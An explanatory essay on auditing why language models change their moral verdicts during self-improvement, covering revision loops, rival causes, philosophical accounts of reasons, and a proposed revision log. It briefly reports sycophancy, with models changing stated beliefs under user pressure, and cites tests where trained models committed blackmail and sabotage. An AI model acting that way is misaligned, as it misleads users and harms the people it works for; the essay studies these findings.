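# Auditing the reasons behind moral revisions in self-improving language models

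## How language models come to revise their moral views

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and the same ability lets it answer questions, including moral ones such as whether a son may refuse to care for a father who beat him, or whether an employee should report a friend. Its answers can change when developers retrain it. Developers also use the models themselves to write criticism, sample answers and scores for the retraining. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude writes several kinds of training data and ranks possible responses, and that this material can be used to train future versions of Claude.

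When a model's moral answers shift during self-improvement, nobody can look up whether the new answers are better. One proposed check, called a reasons audit, traces whether the shift came from an argument or some other identifiable reason, or was a by-product of training. This is separate from checking whether the new view is correct. Most of the relevant experiments studied value change or model explanations in general and were not full audits of moral revisions, so they provide only indirect evidence about such audits.

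### What counts as a moral view

A model's moral view on a question is the verdict or stance it tends to give. Its answers can vary even when the question stays the same, because a model usually picks its words partly at random from a range of likely ones. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When they submitted the same text three times, the models gave differing verdicts on roughly 4 to 13 percent of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. In a smaller sample of unaltered dilemmas, moving the instructions from the user's message to a separate slot for standing instructions changed 22.5 percent of verdicts.

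Morally irrelevant material can also have a large effect on a model's judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that inserting emotionally charged images and stories into existing moral tests shifted judgments by over 30 percent, even in unambiguous scenarios.

A single answer is weak evidence of a moral view. The view is better understood as a distribution of answers across many prompts and samples, which is how *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures it. A moral revision is then a measured change in that distribution, rather than in one answer, either between two versions of a model or between two points in one conversation. For example, a model has revised its view if it approved of some act in 80 of 100 varied trials last month and in 40 of 100 this month.

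This definition is behavioral and leaves open whether a model holds convictions in anything like the human sense. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that its tests of moral judgment measure observable answers and do not establish that a model has an internally grounded moral framework.

### Changes in context and changes in weights

A model's context and weights determine how likely it is to give each possible answer. The context is all the text the model has as input when it answers. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay the same while people use the model.

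Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write a change in context as a move from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *x* is the question, *y* the answer, ∅ an empty history and *c* the accumulated text. They asked models a question, had each debate the topic with another model, and asked again. After ten rounds on moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 percent of its stated beliefs, with no change to its weights. The earlier distribution returns in a new conversation without *c*, unless a memory feature carries over some of the old text.

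Text always precedes a change of this kind, so an auditor can read *c*, delete a paragraph and run the question again. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text becomes part of the context. It may not accurately describe what determined the answer.

Training changes a model's weights, and two methods matter most here. In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each of which adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, some procedure gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) states the goal as finding the weights that maximize the expected reward E[*R*(*y*)], the average score *R* over the answers *y*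 that the model produces. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can find out when a view changed by putting the same questions to successive checkpoints.

Finding out why a model's moral view changed is much harder than finding out that it changed. A change in the weights comes with no stated reason unless someone records one, and it is the sum of many small adjustments, none of which need concern the question on which the view changed. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes an extreme case. Terry fine-tuned two copies of a model on fewer than a hundred short exchanges each, all of which asked for a favorite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states, and the other learned to name teams from the South. The original model had rated its support for gay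 marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, but both new versions occasionally gave a 1. When Terry asked the Southern version to explain that 1, it sometimes defended the number, sometimes said the answer should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. He offers two possible explanations, neither of which has to do with marriage. The training may have taught the model to express opinions at all, or it may have made the model less coherent.

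### Three kinds of revision loop

A revision loop is a procedure that uses a model's own critiques, judgments or outputs to change its later outputs or its weights. There are three main kinds.

A language model can revise a moral answer within a conversation, without any change to its weights. After answering, it is prompted to find faults in its answer and then to write a new one in light of the critique, and the cycle can repeat. Thomas and colleagues tested one template of this type and found that the model's answers matched the labels in their datasets less often than with shorter prompts, though they limit this result to the fixed wording they used. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Mao and colleagues found that performance settles over repeated rounds. They attribute this to the instructions, which activate moral concepts and reduce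 the model's uncertainty, so a stable answer does not prove that the critique found a real fault. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), Liu, Qi and colleagues report that models can recognize immoral content in their own output but struggle to identify its cause, and that their corrections rely on shortcuts.

**Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers.** Here developers keep the rewritten answers and train on them, so that the later model gives the new kind of answer without any critique. The pattern goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, and a recent version comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their procedure runs roughly as follows:

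1. Claude drafts a request from a user who faces an ethical dilemma, then reviews and improves the draft.
2. Claude answers it under an added instruction that encourages responses in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.
3. Claude rereads the exchange beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.
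4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the results.

Most of the method's effect came from the rewriting step. When the researchers left it out, the trained model's rate of misconduct in fictional tests, such as blackmail and sabotage, rose to 19 percent, nineteen times the rate with the step included. Those tests measured conduct, not moral verdicts. In related experiments, the team added instructions to improve the sampled answers and removed them before training. This matters for any audit because the training data contained the improved answers without the instructions that had improved them.

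**Reinforcement learning with the model as its own judge.** The model writes several answers to one dilemma and compares them, and its preferences become the reward. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, and the updated model then writes and judges the next batch. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ran a tournament of this kind at Google DeepMind. Their judge wrote out its reasoning on each pair, but only its overall preference entered the reward, so the written reasoning did not directly affect the weights. More generally, self-reward can reinforce the biases that the model had at the start (*Native Reasoning Models*, 2026).

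### Why inspect the process

In mathematics and programming, revision loops have an outside check. A symbolic verifier can test whether an answer equals the reference answer, and unit tests can run a piece of code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and how the model reached it matters little. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that no rule-based verifier exists for ethical justifications. Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with human labels, but a high score shows agreement with the people who wrote the labels, which is a poor test when a revision might improve on common opinion.

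The alternative is to examine how the model arrived at its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral scenarios built for this purpose, on the premise that a dilemma can have several defensible conclusions. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about the scenarios, such as whether a response identifies a particular consideration. To test whether the criteria favored one side, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant.

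So it is possible to grade moral reasoning without first deciding which verdict is right. But if good arguments for opposite conclusions score alike, the score cannot be used to choose between those conclusions. It also does not show whether the written reasoning produced the verdict, which is the question a reasons audit examines.

### Acceptable drivers and rival causes

The question for the audit is whether a moral revision happened because of an identifiable reason and would not have happened without it. Three kinds of reason qualify. Take a model that usually approves of a parent reading a teenager's private messages, and that later usually disapproves:

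- An argument may have changed the view, for instance that secret surveillance destroys the trust on which a parent's influence depends.
- A new consideration may have done so, such as the fact that the messages also contain the confidences of friends.
- The change may have resolved an inconsistency, if the model had all along condemned reading a spouse's messages in similar circumstances.

The third driver can push a model's views in either direction, because a conflict between two verdicts disappears when either one changes. The model could just as well have come to approve of reading the spouse's messages. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that several methods of improvement without outside feedback amount, exactly or approximately, to a search for answers that fit together and predict one another. Their theory predicts that these methods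 succeed when the original model is already a good approximation to the source of the correct answers, but in ethics it is disputed whether that condition holds.

A revision may also be an optimization artifact, caused by features of the training signal that have no bearing on the moral question. Some apparent revisions come from the conversation or from how the model's views are measured. An audit therefore has to rule out at least five rival causes.

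A model may revise a moral view simply because one side of the question appears more often in its training examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on survey answers and controlled the share that matched each of two demographic groups. On questions that the training covered, models that answered directly leaned further toward the majority side than the data did. The training answers were choices among survey options, with no arguments.

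If the judge prefers a certain style, training will make that style more common, and the model's moral verdicts may change with it. In the Google DeepMind tournament, words such as "must" and "should" were more strongly associated with reward than any other linguistic feature.

*User pressure.* Models tend to side with the user regardless of the merits (sycophancy), so persistence or an appeal to authority may work as well as an argument. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its stated beliefs when another model tried to persuade it with information, and 64.4 percent when the persuader relied on "elite cues." The small gap suggests that much of the change did not depend on the information.

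The way a question is worded can make a model appear to have revised its moral views when it has not. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma without asking for a verdict, the share of responses that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. An auditor who used one format for the old checkpoint and the other for the new one would find a large change of view even if the model had not changed.

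*Random variation between runs.* Training involves random choices controlled by a number called a seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes repeatedly training a small model on the same data with the same settings. The model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. The score measures harmful answers, not moral views, but nothing suggests that moral views are unaffected by the seed.

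These causes can mix with real reasons. A training set that favors certain conclusions may also contain good arguments for them, and the revision alone does not show whether the imbalance or the arguments caused it.

### One change of verdict, two explanations

One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's dilemmas comes from a man whose girlfriend often has severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asked him to make her Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. His post ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models answered that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models now blamed the man, and their explanations described him as paternalistic or as not respecting her autonomy.

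Autonomy is a good reason, but it was available from the start, since the man concedes in the original post that she is an adult who can make her own decisions. The new sentence may have added a consideration by showing that he has no doubt about his own conduct. Or the models may respond to self-justifying phrases as such, with the remarks about autonomy coming afterward. Across the whole collection, such phrases raised blame of the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

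Suppose the same change appeared between two checkpoints in response to the same post. It could have come from an argument in the training data about respecting adults' choices over their own bodies, or from a judge that scored firm verdicts higher. In both cases, the later checkpoint might blame the man and cite the woman's autonomy.

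## When a change of moral view is owed to reasons

A model that blames the man in the Earl Grey dilemma and cites his girlfriend's autonomy has given a good reason for its verdict, but it may not have reached the verdict because of that reason. Philosophers have spent decades studying what it takes for a person to believe something because of a reason, mostly in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Their work applies to language models only to the extent that a model's tendency to give a verdict can stand in for a belief.

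### Holding a view for a reason

A justifying reason counts in favor of a view, while a cause produces the view or keeps it in place. The survey article *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains her beliefs but is not a reason she has for them. Bobby thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie, so he does have a reason, though a bad one. Suppose Bobby has also received a letter in which the friend announces a visit, but he ignored it. He then has a good reason for his belief but does not hold the belief for that reason.

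Bobby's belief lacks a link to the letter. Philosophers call this link the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it, and describes it as a generally accepted requirement for justified belief. Philosophers agree much less on what the relation consists in.

Most accounts are causal, holding that a view rests on a reason when the reason causes or sustains the view in the right way. It is hard to say what "the right way" is, as an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga shows. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't evidence for it. A moral argument could affect a language model in a similarly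 indirect way. If a passage changes the model's verdicts only because it sounds like an expert wrote it, and a nonsensical passage in the same tone would have changed them just as much, then the passage caused the revision, but its argument was not the reason for it.

Other philosophers hold a doxastic account, on which it is enough to believe that the reason is a good one. Their main support is a case devised by Keith Lehrer. The evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence, finds a complicated proof of this, and recognizes that it is correct. But the crimes are so gruesome, and he so wants the killer of all eight victims caught, that the proof alone could never have convinced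 him. He is convinced only because of the cards. Lehrer thinks that the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing, because if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer does not know that his client is innocent.

A reasons audit has to use Goldman's view, because a reason-driven change is one that would not have happened without the reason. There is also a practical argument for this. If the cards had pointed to guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client was guilty, and the proof would not have prevented the mistake. A model is in the same position when it writes a sound argument for a verdict that something else determined. Its next verdict may be wrong and still come with an equally fluent argument.

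Doxastic accounts also have trouble with people who pick up their opinions about reasons from someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ezekiel, whose cult leader convinces him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be odd to conclude that Ezekiel's belief that it is raining now rests on his belief in God. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, and they sometimes confabulate reasons for what they do and think. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a more extreme case, in which a demon leaves someone's beliefs true and their reasons adequate but secretly makes the beliefs rest on bad reasons.

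It also matters whether a reason first produced a belief or sustains it now. Most people cannot remember how they came to believe that tigers are native to Asia, so whatever first convinced them no longer sustains the belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account that concerns only the present, in which a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. For a retrained model, finding what changed a view and finding what sustains it are different investigations. An argument may have changed the model's view in March, and by June the view may persist for other reasons, so that refuting the argument no longer has any effect. An audit of a revision is mainly concerned with why the view changed in March.

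### The counterfactual condition

The definition of a reason-driven change suggests testing for one by removing the argument, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the view still changes. If the view no longer changes, the argument made the difference.

This test fails when two causes would each have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such overdetermination with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the center. The corner legs can hold the table up without the center leg, and the center leg can hold it up without them. Removing either support makes no difference, but obviously something is holding up the table. Now suppose that a training set contains a strong argument against reading a teenager's messages, along with a surplus of examples that happen to disapprove of it, and that either would change the model's view:

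| | Argument present | Argument absent |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus present | View changes | View changes |
| Surplus absent | View changes | View stays |

The actual training run is in the upper left cell. The view still changes if an auditor removes only the argument or only the surplus. An auditor who relied on these two tests would conclude that neither cause mattered, although at least one of them produced the revision.

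Kevin McCain's account of basing handles this case better. McCain requires that a reason be a direct and actual cause of the belief, and also asks whether the belief would survive if the reason stayed in place and all the other direct causes lost their effect. If it would, the reason was enough to support it. For the model, that situation is the lower left cell. On this account, a view can rest on a good argument even though a bad cause would have produced the same view. To check this, an auditor has to run all four combinations, which takes more work than deleting one paragraph.

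Overdetermination can also be partial, because a moral view is a distribution of answers. Suppose a model's approval of some act falls from 80 trials in 100 to 40, but would have fallen only to 45 without the argument, or without the surplus. Removing either one alone restores just 5 of the 40 lost points, so an auditor who tested them one at a time might look for a third cause that does not exist.

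Even with all four combinations, the lower left cell shows only that the argument could have changed the view, not that it did so in the actual run. Marshall Swain set this difference aside so that the belief of Lehrer's lawyer could count as resting on good reasons. On his account, a belief can rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Joseph Tolliver replied with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she somehow lost the measurement but kept both beliefs, the period would support her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on the period, which is backwards. With a language model, successive checkpoints can rule out the argument as the cause if they show that the view had already changed before the argument appeared in training.

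### Moves that remove an error

Showing that an argument changed a view does not show that the change was good. To judge whether it was, Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), proposes examining the move from one view to the other. He argues that philosophers make this judgment harder than it is by looking for neutral criteria that both sides of a dispute must accept, then scoring each view separately and comparing the scores. In deep moral disputes, there may be no such criteria.

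Sometimes the new view explains the old one's difficulties. Aristotelian physicists held that nothing moves without a mover, and they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball going after it has left the cannon. Galileo's physics explained both the cannonball's motion and why his predecessors had struggled to account for it. Nobody can give an equally plausible account of a move from Galileo back to Aristotle. In other cases, the old view cannot explain the new one's success. Earlier science could not explain the mastery of nature that followed Galileo, and its defenders eventually could no longer dismiss that mastery as irrelevant to knowledge.

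The form of argument that matters most for an audit shows that a change of view removed an error. Taylor thinks we can sometimes recognize this without comparing results, for example when the change resolves a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of a relevant factor that someone had neglected. Joe is not sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. He then realizes that love and resentment are compatible, and is certain that he loves her. Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings out of a half-conscious belief that the eldest child is owed more. Once he recognizes this belief, he rejects it. Joe and Pete trust their new views because of how they arrived at them. This reverses the usual order of justification, in which we first show that the new view is correct and then conclude that the change was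 an improvement.

This comes close to what a reasons audit is meant to do. Taylor is careful to claim only that the new view is better than the one it replaced. A third view may be better than both.

Calling Joe's change the removal of a confusion assumes that love and resentment are compatible. Someone who thought that real love excludes resentment would say that Joe had persuaded himself of something false. Pete's case is more delicate still, because his new description of himself matches the one his parents had given to a social worker. An auditor therefore cannot label a change "error removed" while staying neutral on every moral question. The auditor can usefully stay neutral on the final verdict, but has to take a position on the step that led to it.

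### Why consistency does not choose a direction

Resolving a contradiction looks like the most neutral of Taylor's error-removing moves, since everyone can agree that contradictory views cannot all be right. It is also the idea behind reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One starts with considered judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that account for them, and adjusts both until they fit. Brophy (2025) explains in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that either the principles or the judgments may be revised. The principle that the majority's will is just may seem plausible, but Rawls revises it because it conflicts with the judgment that people have an inviolable right to freedom of conscience. In other cases, a well-supported principle overrides a judgment. Norman Daniels later described a wide version of the method,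 which also draws on independently supported background theories, for instance from psychology or the social sciences.

A single contradiction can therefore have several repairs. Take a model that accepts three claims:

1. Adult children must care for their aging parents.
2. This man is the aging father of that son.
3. That son may refuse to care for him, because the father beat him as a child.

The claims cannot all be true. Assuming the second is a plain fact, the model can give up the third and tell the son that he must help. It can give up the first and hold that adult children owe their parents no care. Or it can limit the first to parents who treated their children decently. The first repair obliges even the beaten son to help, the second frees even the son of a kind father, and the third obliges the kind father's son but not the beaten one. In each case, an auditor could correctly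 report that the model had resolved an inconsistency.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium do not deny this. Brophy lists multiple equilibria among the classic objections and gives the standard reply that one can compare them as scientists compare theories, by explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. This reply is of limited help in the case of the son. Obliging everyone is simpler, but an exception for cruel parents fits more of most people's judgments, and the method has no agreed way to weigh simplicity against fit. A related objection is that the method only makes the prejudices it starts from consistent. Its defenders answer that one should first discard judgments made in haste or out of self-interest, and then use background theories to challenge the rest. Whether this is enough depends on how independent the theories are of the judgments, and in a language model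 both come from the same training text.

Some revision loops determine in advance what will be revised. In Constitutional AI, as Brophy points out, the model can interpret its constitution but not amend it, so when an answer conflicts with the constitution, the model changes the answer. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the outcome then reflects which of the two could be revised as well as which had better support.

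### What the theory of coherence optimization proves

The most precise account of what happens when a model makes its own answers consistent is the theory of Qiu and colleagues. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each of many questions, and call it π. Its coherence is

χ(π) = log₂ *p*(*a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the answers and *p* is the probability that the starting model gives to each answer after the previous ones. If the order of the questions makes no difference, the sum equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. Coherence is high when each answer is easy to predict from the others.

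In their example, a model estimates that 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. By its estimates, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35 percent, and so is ketchup on fries, but only 17.5 percent of people choose that pair. The coherence of mayonnaise on both is log₂ 0.3, about −1.74, against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the more coherent answer, even though mayonnaise is the less popular choice for each food alone. Coherence depends entirely on the starting model, and one that associated mustard with ketchup more strongly would have picked that pair.

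The central theorem concerns a learner who also has *N* questions with known correct answers. The learner chooses the set π that maximizes

accuracy on the *N* questions − √[(−2 log₂ *P*(π) + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

Here *P*(π) is the probability of the set under some prior, and δ is a small chance that the guarantee fails. The subtracted term penalizes sets that the prior makes improbable. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the chosen answers and show that the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They recommend a pretrained language model as the best available approximation to this ideal prior.

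Several conditions limit what the result implies for ethics. It holds when δ is extremely small, which Qiu and colleagues call a strong assumption, so it concerns the worst cases. They stress that the method with the best lower bound need not be the best in practice, and they did not compare theirs with the alternatives. The order of examples somewhat affects real language models, so the coherence formula only approximates a joint probability.

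More importantly, the theorem includes known correct answers, whereas many revision loops have none and optimize coherence alone. For these loops, the theory offers only a conjecture that the pretrained model already contains the information from its training examples, so maximizing coherence is equivalent to including known answers if the number of new questions is right. Qiu and colleagues support this with a heuristic argument. They warn that the damage to accuracy can be arbitrarily large if the new questions fall in a niche that the earlier training hardly covered.

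The guarantee also depends on what "correct" refers to. If the distribution behind the correct answers is how people write about morality, a pretrained model may well approximate it, but then the guarantee is only of agreement with prevailing opinion. If it is moral truth, nobody knows how close the model is. The experiments do not help decide this, because they measured improvement on subjects with answer keys. On school mathematics problems, a small model's average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over 40 rounds. The average of each run's best round was 45.9 percent. Choosing the best round in hindsight inflates that figure, but the researchers did find that too much optimization can do harm, and they suggest stopping early. Training experiments with moral dilemmas have also shown that consistency can rise without judgment improving.

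Qiu and colleagues anticipate the worry that coherence might lead to a consistent but false view, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that pretraining rules out most such views, and that bad ideologies tend to prove incoherent with new observations over time. Their example is the conflict between slavery and the idea of universal human rights. But this conflict, too, had more than one resolution. The American senator John C. Calhoun defended slavery and removed the contradiction by rejecting the claim that all men are born free and equal. Explaining why abolition was the right resolution requires a claim about slavery, or about human beings, that goes beyond consistency.

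### Who controls the change

Nora Ammann judges changes of values by another feature of the process, self-determination. In the sequence *The Value Change Problem*, she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems will increasingly be able to affect which changes occur. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change came about. She gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks, and gradually learns to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley's case, which falls somewhere between the other two, is a drift into obsession through videos picked by a recommendation system. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste cannot explain why Elsa's case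 is disturbing. Ammann's provisional explanation is that Daniel's change was self-determined, because he could have stopped or changed course at any time.

It is disputed whether a change can be objectionable in this way without a manipulator. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) argues that conversations with AI can alienate people from their own identity by changing their values without their noticing, and that designers should take this problem into account. The paper replies to a critic, Aboodi, who sees no independent problem unless manipulation caused the shift.

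Self-determination and reasons usually go together in human life, but they are different things. Daniel had no argument for jazz, only an inkling that there was something to appreciate. Conversely, the cult could have given Elsa good reasons against her will by forcing her to sit through excellent lectures on harmony. The criterion is also hard to apply to a model in a revision loop, which normally cannot halt its own training. Taken literally, it would make every change of weights illegitimate, including those that a good argument produced. A weaker version might require that the developers be able to notice and reverse the change. That would be sensible for safety, but it would no longer concern the model's self-determination. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy has a drawback even among humans, since it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful.

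### Debunking and the genetic fallacy

Tracing a revision to an imbalance in the training data is a small debunking argument, which explains a view by a cause unrelated to whether the view is true. The best-known example in ethics is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People in most cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return good treatment. A creature that regarded kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants, so it is no surprise that humans do not. Street concludes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our values, although culture and rational reflection have shaped them too.

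This poses a problem for moral realists, who believe that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. If evolution had no relation to these truths, it could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of our moral judgments are probably off track. Realists could say instead that evolution favored ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but Street argues that this is a scientific hypothesis and unacceptable as one. She takes the dilemma as a reason to give up realism. It doesn't count against the view that moral truth depends on our attitudes.

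Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends moral realism by arguing that one of the realist's two answers is tenable if a certain normative claim is true, and the other if it is false. On this view, the Darwinian story adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. The reply shows how hard it is to debunk a moral view without assuming anything about morality, because whether a cause led people astray depends partly on which moral view is right.

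A more general complaint is that debunkers commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A surplus of disapproving examples could push a model toward a view that happens to be right. A careful debunker accepts this and claims only that the view's origin gives no reason to believe it, since independent arguments might still support it. An auditor who finds that a view is an artifact can therefore avoid the fallacy by reporting it as unsupported so far rather than wrong.

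Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the accusation that you only believe something because you are a liberal, or a Christian, or an American. Such influences are everywhere. Some philosophers infer that many of our beliefs are unjustified, and others infer that there can't be much wrong with the influences. Vavova takes a middle position: on learning of such an influence, you should lose confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases," in which learning about an irrelevant factor is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief, and the sensible response is to investigate further. Many audit findings would probably be of this kind.

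Debunking a revision does not show that the earlier view was right. The earlier checkpoint's views also came from training data, in proportions that nobody chose for their moral merit. If an imbalance in the fine-tuning set is a reason to distrust the new verdict, an imbalance in the original text may be an equally good reason to distrust the old one. Restoring the old checkpoint may be prudent for other reasons, such as developers knowing its behavior better, but the debunking argument is not a reason to restore it.

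### Do reasons make moral views better?

We have assumed so far that it is good for reasons to drive a revision. But not all revisions driven by reasons are improvements, and some revisions with other causes are.

People can reason well from bad premises and end up with worse moral views. Taylor observes that when the Nazis tried to justify their killings, they never attacked the ban on murder directly. They claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, or that they posed a mortal danger. He considers these claims so absurd that a moment's calm thought is almost enough to reject them, and he is right about the propagandists. But someone who sincerely believed in the danger could have reached a monstrous conclusion by valid steps, and an audit of their reasoning would find a new consideration, a principle and an inference connecting them.

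In a sufficiently unjust society, even honest attention to the evidence can mislead. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell consider societies that deny women or people of color all but the most basic education and confine them to menial work. The excluded have little chance to show what they can do, so daily experience seems to confirm that they are less rational, which is the belief people use to justify excluding them. A model that learned from the writings of such a society could become more prejudiced by revising its views in response to considerations that really did support the revision, given everything it had read.

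History is evidence against the other part of the claim, that moral views improve only through reasons. Taylor, who defends the power of moral argument, grants that argument alone did not produce the revolution in the status of women. He thinks it contributed by forcing opponents to explain why women should be an exception to principles they already accepted. Buchanan and Powell draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on how groups that profit from injustice misjudge its victims. Power protects these groups from encounters in which the victims could make claims on them as equals, and such encounters may be essential for forming justified moral beliefs. For example, Alexis de Tocqueville quotes a letter from a French aristocrat to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes first as a caring grandmother, and then remarks approvingly that the authorities have broken the leader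 of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She seems to have lacked any experience of these neighbors as people whose suffering counted, and it is not obvious that she also lacked an argument.

A defender of the audit can accommodate part of this. Meeting the protesters might have given the grandmother new considerations, which are among the reasons an audit looks for. But social struggle also works by changing laws, habits and who holds power, and people's views sometimes change as a result without anyone weighing reasons. Similarly, a developer might remove a model's prejudice by training it on thousands of fair verdicts that contain no arguments. This would improve the model, but the auditor would find no argument behind the change.

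The same disagreement divides philosophers of moral progress. Rahel Jaeggi, in *Progress and Regression* (2025), holds that progress lies in how a society changes. A society makes progress when it responds to crises by learning from experience, and regresses when something systematically blocks this learning. This view is attractive partly because it does not require ranking cultures by how closely they resemble one's own, which people have done to excuse colonial violence.

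Critics reply that we recognize progress by its content. When infant mortality falls from 40 percent to almost nothing, or when gay people can live without fear of violence, things have become better because children survive and people are free, whatever was learned along the way. Learning is not enough for progress either. The officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews were also using experience to solve what they saw as a problem. Jaeggi could answer that a genocidal regime is a prime example of blocked learning. This may well be right, but it is hard to explain what was blocked without mentioning that the regime's aims were evil. Critics can also object that a procedural standard still ranks societies, since some will have learned more than others.

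The case for judging progress by content is a strong objection to the idea that progress consists in a good process, but a weaker objection to the idea that a good process is evidence of progress. People have often been confident about the content of morality and wrong, so Buchanan and Powell treat every current list of moral improvements as provisional. They still count better compliance with valid moral norms as progress, so their view is not purely procedural. But they think judgments about progress are more reliable when people form them under favorable conditions, which include good factual information, discussion open to other points of view, safeguards against predictable biases, and awareness of a norm's past revisions and its alternatives. If developers retrain a language model every few months, someone must keep a record of those revisions and alternatives to meet the last condition.

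## Keeping a log of moral revisions

Anyone who later wants to know why a model's moral view changed will depend on what its developers wrote down at the time. A revision log would record, for each moral revision, the earlier view, the later view, the stated reason and the intervention that produced the change. The log is only a proposal, but parts of it have precedents in early artificial intelligence research and in the notes that companies publish when they change their models' rules. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo et al., 2026) proposes a similar document, a transition report, for shifts in model behavior generally.

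### What an entry needs

An entry starts with the earlier and later views, each given as a rate over the same set of prompts, with a margin of error. It should also include the prompts and their format, so that an auditor can rule out a difference in format as the cause of the change.

The entry then states the argument and lists its premises one by one, in terms more specific than "respect for autonomy." For the Earl Grey dilemma, the premises might be that adults may decide what they drink, that repeated questions pressure them, and that a bout of anxiety is not serious enough to justify the pressure. A reviewer could agree that the questions pressure the girlfriend but still think that severe anxiety justifies some pressure.

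The entry also needs to record which alternatives the model or its developers rejected, and why. "Resolved an inconsistency" would describe all three repairs in the case of the son and his violent father, so the entry has to include the reason the model ended up with one of them.

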